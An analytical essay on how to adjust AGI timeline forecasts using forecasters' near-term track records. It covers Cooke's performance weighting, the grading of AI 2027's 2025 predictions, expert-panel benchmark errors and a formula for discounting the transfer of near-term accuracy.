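Suppose Grace and Hugo each give 90% ranges for ten seed questions. Grace's ranges miss two of the answers and Hugo's miss five. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the answer, there would be a 26% chance of at least two misses but only a 0.16% chance of at least five. Even if Hugo's narrower ranges earn him twice Grace's information score, she gets about 80 times his weight. (The real calculation also uses the experts' medians.) Such gaps are normal, and across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the best expert's C was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

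Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when the analysts scored both methods on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Because that test is easy, Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both methods on the other 20%, averaging the results over all possible splits. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

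On the new seeds, the performance-weighted combination beat the equal-weighted one because it was about twice as informative, though it had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy. The size of this success depends on how much one values informativeness over accuracy. For AGI dates, a similar result would mean a narrower range of years that was somewhat less well calibrated.

Before these results appeared, critics had questioned how well the method performed on new questions. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights from the rest. Performance weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, but the result was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke objects, reasonably but in defense of his own model, that leaving out one seed question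 biases the test against it. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the combination has to predict that question.

A more serious difficulty for AGI dates is that all these tests use experts' performance on some seed questions, whose answers are known, to predict their performance on other seed questions. Analysts can rarely observe the quantity they wanted to know, so the tests don't show whether skill on the seeds carries over to it. Cooke's model requires seeds to come from the experts' field, and questions about AI benchmarks would meet that condition. A stricter condition would be that the seeds call for the same judgment as the target. Benchmark questions mostly fail it because they test judgments of how fast AI is improving, not of how much further it must improve to reach AGI.

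Himmelstein and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of resemblance matters. As a simple version of Cooke's method, they gave their forecasters a true-or-false quiz about current world affairs and asked how confident they were in each answer. Overconfidence on the quiz correlated only weakly with forecasting accuracy (about −0.15), much less than past forecasting accuracy did with later accuracy. The quiz covered world affairs, as the forecasts did, but it didn't involve forecasting. It was also an unreliable measure, so a better quiz might have predicted accuracy better.

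The formula for C also assumes that an expert's misses are independent, but misses on AI benchmarks rarely are. If one strong model caused all five of Hugo's misses, giving him 1/80 of Grace's weight would be far too harsh.

### The Metaculus tournament on AI progress

In the AI forecasting tournament that Prieto analysed, the Metaculus community was too cautious about benchmarks but too optimistic about computing power and the number of research papers. Correcting its AGI date using only the benchmark errors would therefore move the date earlier, while using only the computing power errors would move it later.

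To reconcile the errors, Prieto suggests that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but he doubts this explanation. One of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The revenue surprise of 2025 also counts against the explanation.

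He found no sign that accuracy fell as the range increased from under a year to about two years, but his data are also compatible with the crowd losing all its skill within a year. His 95% interval for the effect of range on the logarithmic score was −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. He doesn't state the unit, but it is almost certainly a day, because 69 questions with such varied scores couldn't give so precise an estimate per month or year. The interval therefore allows a change of up to 0.73 in either direction over a year. The average score was only 0.70, where zero means no better than a flat distribution.

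The analysis also did not include the questions with the longest horizons. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, some with horizons of more than six years, and only 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023.

A precise result at two years would still leave forecasts over decades uncertain, because different errors dominate at different ranges. Suppose capability, measured in logarithms, grows at a long-run average rate, with random yearly variation that has a standard deviation of 0.3. A forecaster's estimate of the long-run rate is typically wrong by 0.1 a year. After T years, the variance of the forecaster's error is

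0.3² × T + 0.1² × T²

| Years ahead | Variance from yearly variation | Variance from the wrong long-run rate | Share from the wrong rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.80 | 4.00 | 69% |

A two-year score in this example mostly reflects whether those two years were unusually fast or slow. The forecaster's mistake about the long-run rate has little effect on that score, although it causes most of the error at 20 years. Averaging reduces the noise only with the square root of the number of years, so it would take 36 years of results to make the noise half as large as the mistake.

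## Adjusting an AGI date for near-term errors

An evaluator can use near-term errors to stretch a forecaster's whole schedule, shift a group's date in the direction that would have corrected its recent errors, or keep every date and change how much weight each forecaster gets. These methods can give quite different AGI dates from the same record.

### Rescaling AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numerical predictions for specific dates. Their scenario starts in April 2025, and in it AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

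The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 of those numbers with what happened in 2025. For each one, the project estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the start. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after the start, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

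Other measures came out very differently:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The curve on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A central curve from the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
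| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |

Across all the measures, the project estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and it lengthened the scenario's schedule to match. The scenario has full automation of coding in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after April 2025.

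- 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, which is December 2027.
- 32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months, which is May 2029.

The project rounds these to late 2027 and mid-2029. It also expects computing power for training, and the number of human researchers, to grow more slowly than before. To account for this, it chose settings for its own model of AI progress that reproduced those dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help with designing better chips, which would shorten the second stage.

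About eight of the eleven months of delay in the first calculation come from assuming that progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace after 2025. In the nine months to the end of 2025, progress at that rate covered about six months of the scenario. If progress had returned to the scenario's pace in January 2026, full automation of coding would come about three months late, in April 2027.

That assumption is shaky, since the measures need not keep the same pace. The time horizon was on schedule in 2025, but the scenario's curve then steepens sharply, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best figure in early May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, and doubling every four months would bring that to only about 12 hours by the end of December. An accelerating curve and a plain exponential look alike at first, so accuracy in the first year is weak evidence of which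 one is right. Revenue, by contrast, is ahead of the scenario, which has the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026. Press reports put OpenAI near $70 billion at the end of September.

### Which predictions to average

The 65% also depends on how the project averaged its results. It averaged within categories first, so that each category counted once, and the versions it displayed ran from 58% to 66%. Averaging over the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Applying the same division to each figure gives these dates, before any correction for slower growth in computing power:

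| Pace | Method | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | Lowest of the category averages | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | The project's headline figure | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the individual predictions | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the individual predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |

Using the median of the individual predictions instead of the headline figure brings superintelligence forward by 11 months on the same evidence. The project prefers to use categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Its uncertainty is mostly about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can measure capability directly. That is a sensible reason, and the seven predictions about computing power were not independent tests. However, a category with one or two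 badly measured predictions then counts as much as a category with seven.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the method. It used 75% for its new date:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.6

That is mid-2027 for the group's Automated Coder milestone. At 60%, the date would be early 2028.

The project changed what it graded between the 65% and 75% figures, so the increase doesn't establish that progress sped up. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and had begun to estimate the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. There are good reasons to retire old predictions, but testing for an acceleration would require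 grading both periods by the same rules.

The scenario's largest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a team member relayed the point that public awareness of AI doesn't affect how fast it improves. He thought the project perhaps should have left the category out, which would have given an earlier date. One reader agreed, but objected to the team's suggestion that AI had become more prominent and the survey had missed it. The reader argued that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who find it exciting or alarming.

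Public opinion is irrelevant to the date, so it is right to leave it out. But a team that looks for irrelevant categories only after seeing the grades will tend to exclude the ones it got wrong. The team should decide which predictions count towards the date before anyone grades them.

### Why rescaling assumes the distance was right

Dividing the schedule by 0.65 corrects the scenario's pace but keeps its assumption about how much progress is needed to automate coding. Suppose that automating coding takes twice as much progress as the scenario assumes. The benchmark scores and revenues of 2025 would have been the same, and so would the grade on them. But full automation of coding would take 42 months at the scenario's pace, or 42 ÷ 0.65 = 65 months at the corrected pace, and would arrive in August 2030 instead of December 2027.

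A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had trouble inferring real software engineering ability from performance on coding tasks, since the job involves much more than separate tasks. The reader asked whether some particular SWE-bench score or time horizon would mean that AI could take over the job completely. None of the predictions for 2025 could settle that, because the scenario's authors chose the required level themselves.

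The speed-up of AI research is a partial exception, because it measures how much AI helps the people building the next system. In 2025 it was well behind schedule, while the time horizon on METR's tasks was on schedule. If both results are right, AI that does well on those tasks helps researchers less than the forecasters expected, and the distance to AGI is longer than they thought.

The AI Futures Project had a different explanation. It wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario was therefore too high, and it told a reader that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. On this account, progress during 2025 was real but started from a lower level. That defends the predicted pace but not the date, since a lower starting point means that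 AI has further to go.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the November estimates of 1.7 to 1.9 for Anthropic refer to the same kind of speedup, one of the slowest measures has almost caught up with the scenario, though METR's uncertainty was wide enough that it may not have.

### How the authors moved their own dates

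Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both expected full automation of coding later than the date that came out of the grading. In February 2026 the corrected calculation gave mid-2028, while Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The calculation gave two years from automated coding to superintelligence, which matched Lifland's median, but Kokotajlo expected about one.

Both men had moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier by the summer. The grading was a small part of the reason in August, when Kokotajlo mostly adopted the output of the group's model and then subtracted one month to allow for the 75% pace. He found it striking that rescaling gave nearly the same date as the model's three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue.

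The agreement among the four methods is some reassurance, but less than it would be if they were independent, because the same few people chose the inputs to all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the output of a simpler version before he set some of his numbers.

Lifland used the record differently. The group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in December 2028. He set his own median at 2030 because he thought the model probably had undiscovered mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. So he again set his date later than the model's, but by a smaller margin because the group has tested the new model much more thoroughly. This adjustment corrects for a known tendency to err and doesn't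 depend on any single benchmark.

Their colleague Brendan Halstead made the forecast less confident rather than shifting it earlier or later. The model put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. When a forecaster's near-term errors have gone in both directions, widening the range is usually better than moving the median.

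In August, the group decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, although some members had already been assuming none. Part of any difference between an older date and a newer one may therefore come from the changed assumption.

A commenter pointed out in August that the two men's medians for AI that outperforms top experts had been growing apart for two years, measured as a ratio of the time remaining. Part of that growth would happen even if neither man changed his forecast. If one person expects AGI in 5 years and another in 10, then two years later they expect it in 3 and 8, and the ratio has grown from 2 to about 2.7. Still, the two are colleagues who share their data and their model, and they have not converged, which suggests that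 they disagree about something the data has not measured.

All these changes were small compared with Lifland's three-year shift after METR's November estimate for Anthropic. That estimate, an uncertain measurement of AI's effect on research, changed his date much more than a year of grading predictions about benchmarks and valuations did.

### Correcting an expert panel's date

The AI Futures Project can rescale *AI 2027* because the scenario gives a full schedule. A survey panel gives only a few medians, so any correction to its AGI date has to start from the size and direction of its recent errors.

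In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of the problems. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 will be too low. AI reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

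A reader's comment makes the result look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel answered, the best four models had solved one each, but not all the same one. Together they had already solved three, and GPT-5.2 added two.

With so few problems, luck also matters. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The question counts only the best score, so one lucky model is enough to raise the result. If four such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 18%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the gap between 14% and 33% overstates by how much.

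Their forecasts of METR's time horizon are better evidence. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. That could still be right, but only if the time horizon grows by just 18 minutes in the more than seven months after the May result.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Put together, the experts' answers describe a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, or roughly one every three years. (These are medians of separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert expected exactly this.)

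METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continued after May, the 80% horizon would have passed eight hours around the end of October 2026. Even if this extrapolation is off by a year, the experts' date of 2030 would be too late.

What the panel's AGI date of 2050 should become depends on how the error carries forward. Here are two simple corrections:

| Correction | Assumption | New median |
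| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the head start | AI reaches eight hours three or four years early, and everything after that takes as long as the experts thought | About 2046 or 2047 |
| Rescale the whole wait | Progress takes four months wherever the experts expected seven, all the way to AGI | About 2040 |

The second correction is hard to justify because the experts seem to expect progress to slow greatly after 2026, and a few fast months don't show that they are wrong about the 2030s. The first correction is more modest, but it still treats the time horizon as a stage on the way to AGI.

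There are good reasons to move the date earlier. Both errors were underestimates of AI's progress in coding, which matters because AI that codes well may speed up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in its 2022 tournament, so the underestimation has lasted for years and across different groups of forecasters.

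The main reason to leave the date alone is that the errors are all from software, while the institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation. Wiblin describes tests of messier work, on which AI is much weaker. The bank balance of a San Francisco shop that Claude manages fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Claude handled daily operations tolerably but hardly thought about long-term strategy. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that sets a month of office work in fields such as product management, the best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time. Wiblin adds that nobody can yet tell whether the gap between AI's performance on messy work and on clean work is narrowing or widening.

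The timing of the survey is another reason for caution. The panel gave its AGI date in spring 2026, months after GPT-5.2's programming score, so members who followed the news could already have allowed for it. Panel members do revise their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 of a level on a ten-level scale among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. Adjusting the AGI date for the programming score would therefore partly count it twice. The time-horizon result appeared too late for most of the panel to use, so there is a stronger case for adjusting the date for that result.

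On balance, a shift of a few years seems justified, but not one of ten. The shift also need not be the same for everyone. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, so they did not make the error and their AGI dates don't need correcting for it. The institute has said it wants to find out what the people who are most accurate on such questions believe about other topics, which would be more informative than adjusting the median.

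### An adjustment by hand

Wiblin went through the same exercise with his own forecast in July 2026. He compared seven developments with what he had expected in January, and broke them down into eight pieces of evidence:

- Five pointed to an earlier date. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year sooner than he had guessed, revenue had grown faster, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work, a new model had put progress three months ahead of trend, and giving models more time to think had turned out to cost less than he had believed.
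- One pointed to a later date, which was that AI remained bad at messy work.
- One was ambiguous, a mathematical result by an OpenAI model.
- The growth of METR's time horizon was impressive, but he had expected it, so it didn't count.

His forecast shifted by about one year in total. In January he had said he would be pretty shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these judgments one year earlier.

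His treatment of the time horizon is a good model for other forecasters. He had no reason to change his AGI date when the horizon doubled every four months, because that didn't surprise him, but the median member of the institute's panel was surprised and should change theirs.

Wiblin's one-year shift should be interpreted with caution because part of it only reversed an earlier adjustment. In January, he had argued that much of the progress of 2025 came from letting models think for longer, which would soon make them uneconomical, and he had treated this as a reason for a later date. Redwood Research then found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a human's, and he withdrew much of the argument.

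Wiblin still thinks AI might not take off until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current training methods leave out some essential ability, how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, or whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. He considers these the main questions dividing people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who expect it in 15 to 25 years. Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026 did not directly test any of them.

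### Discounting the superforecasters of 2022

Instead of correcting a group's date, some people give it little weight. 80,000 Hours does this with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048 under Metaculus's definition. It has four reasons:

- They answered before ChatGPT led many people to bring their dates forward.
- They didn't know much about AI.
- Events had already falsified their forecasts of how much computing power developers would use for training.
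- They had proved their skill on political events in the near future, and this might not carry over to a radically new technology decades away.

The first reason is sound, but it only shows that the date is old, which can be fixed by using a newer one. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel, who used a different definition of AGI, gave a median of 2047. They made that forecast after ChatGPT's release, so a sceptic can no longer explain a late date by saying that the forecasters hadn't seen it.

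Lack of knowledge about AI is a weaker explanation for late AGI dates than it used to be. On the 2026 panel, the AI experts gave a slightly later median date than the superforecasters. If ignorance of AI made people choose late dates, the superforecasters' median should have been later.

The failed forecasts of computing power should count when adjusting an AGI date, because most models of AI progress depend on growth in computing power. They are a reason to correct the superforecasters' estimate of how fast AI will progress, but not their estimate of how much progress AGI requires.

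The doubt about long-range skill applies to everybody. 80,000 Hours lists the same weakness for Metaculus and for Samotsvety, the forecasting team that expected AGI much sooner. So the doubt only justifies relying less on anyone's track record, not preferring an early date to a late one.

80,000 Hours is fairly even-handed with the other groups too. It notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027, and that in 2023, when AI could perhaps already do so, they said 2025. Their median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress but too optimistic, so progress will probably be slower than they expect, "maybe only by a few years". It gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility,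 though many experts doubt it.

### Reweighting forecasters

80,000 Hours sets its weights by judgment. A formula at least makes the judgment visible. The evaluator can discount the likelihood ratio between two forecasters' records before applying it to their AGI dates:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵏ

The power k stands for transfer, or how much near-term accuracy counts towards the AGI date, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). In bits, k is the fraction of the near-term credit that carries over, so 2 bits become half a bit when k is 0.25.

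Suppose Iris gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and Jack gives it 10%. An observer who trusts them equally takes the average, 30%. Their near-term predictions then resolve, giving a likelihood ratio of 4 between the two forecasters.

| k | Weights | Blended chance if the record favours Iris | Blended chance if it favours Jack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 1.41 to 1 | 33% | 27% |
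| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 42% | 18% |

For the second row, 4 to the power 0.25 is 1.41, so Iris gets 1.41/2.41 of the weight, or 59%. The blend is then 0.59 × 50% + 0.41 × 10% = 33%. The rule treats early and late dates alike, and an evaluator who chooses k before knowing which forecaster has the better record can't use it to bias the result toward either one.

After a rough allowance for related questions, the four AI results from the 2022 tournament favoured the AI specialists over the superforecasters by about 5 to 1. The specialists gave a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 33%, full transfer of the 5 to 1 ratio gives 42%, and a k of 0.25 gives 36%.

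An evaluator has to allow for related questions before applying k. This allowance corrects for how much the results show about near-term skill, while k reflects whether that skill matters for AGI. An evaluator who merges the two into a single discount will probably count one of them twice or leave it out. The two forecasters' AGI dates should also be blended only after both forecasters have updated them for the results.

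No study has established a value for k. The tests so far were too weak to rule out a useful amount of transfer. Forecasting skill persists over months, which is a reason to set k above zero but doesn't determine how far above. The commenter who counted the olympiad bet at about 7% of its full value was in effect using a k of 0.07. For Iris and Jack, that would raise the blend from 30% to 31%.

The formula has another weakness, which appears only with long records. Suppose Iris does so well that the likelihood ratio reaches 1,000. Even with k at 0.25, she gets 85% of the weight, and the blend rises to 44%. But if all those questions tested the pace of AI progress, the ratio is only weak evidence about whether she is right about the distance.

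An alternative is to assume a 25% chance, also unmeasured, that near-term accuracy carries over in full and a 75% chance that it is irrelevant. At a likelihood ratio of 4, this gives the same 33% as before. At 1,000 it gives 35%, and it never goes higher, however many benchmarks Iris predicts correctly. This version suits AGI dates better because it allows for a forecaster who is excellent at predicting benchmarks but wrong about what they lead to.

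Either version can still be useful if the evaluator tries several values of k. If a decision would be the same at 30% and at 42%, the value of k doesn't matter. If the decision would change, it depends on an assumption about transfer, which the evaluator should publish along with the date.
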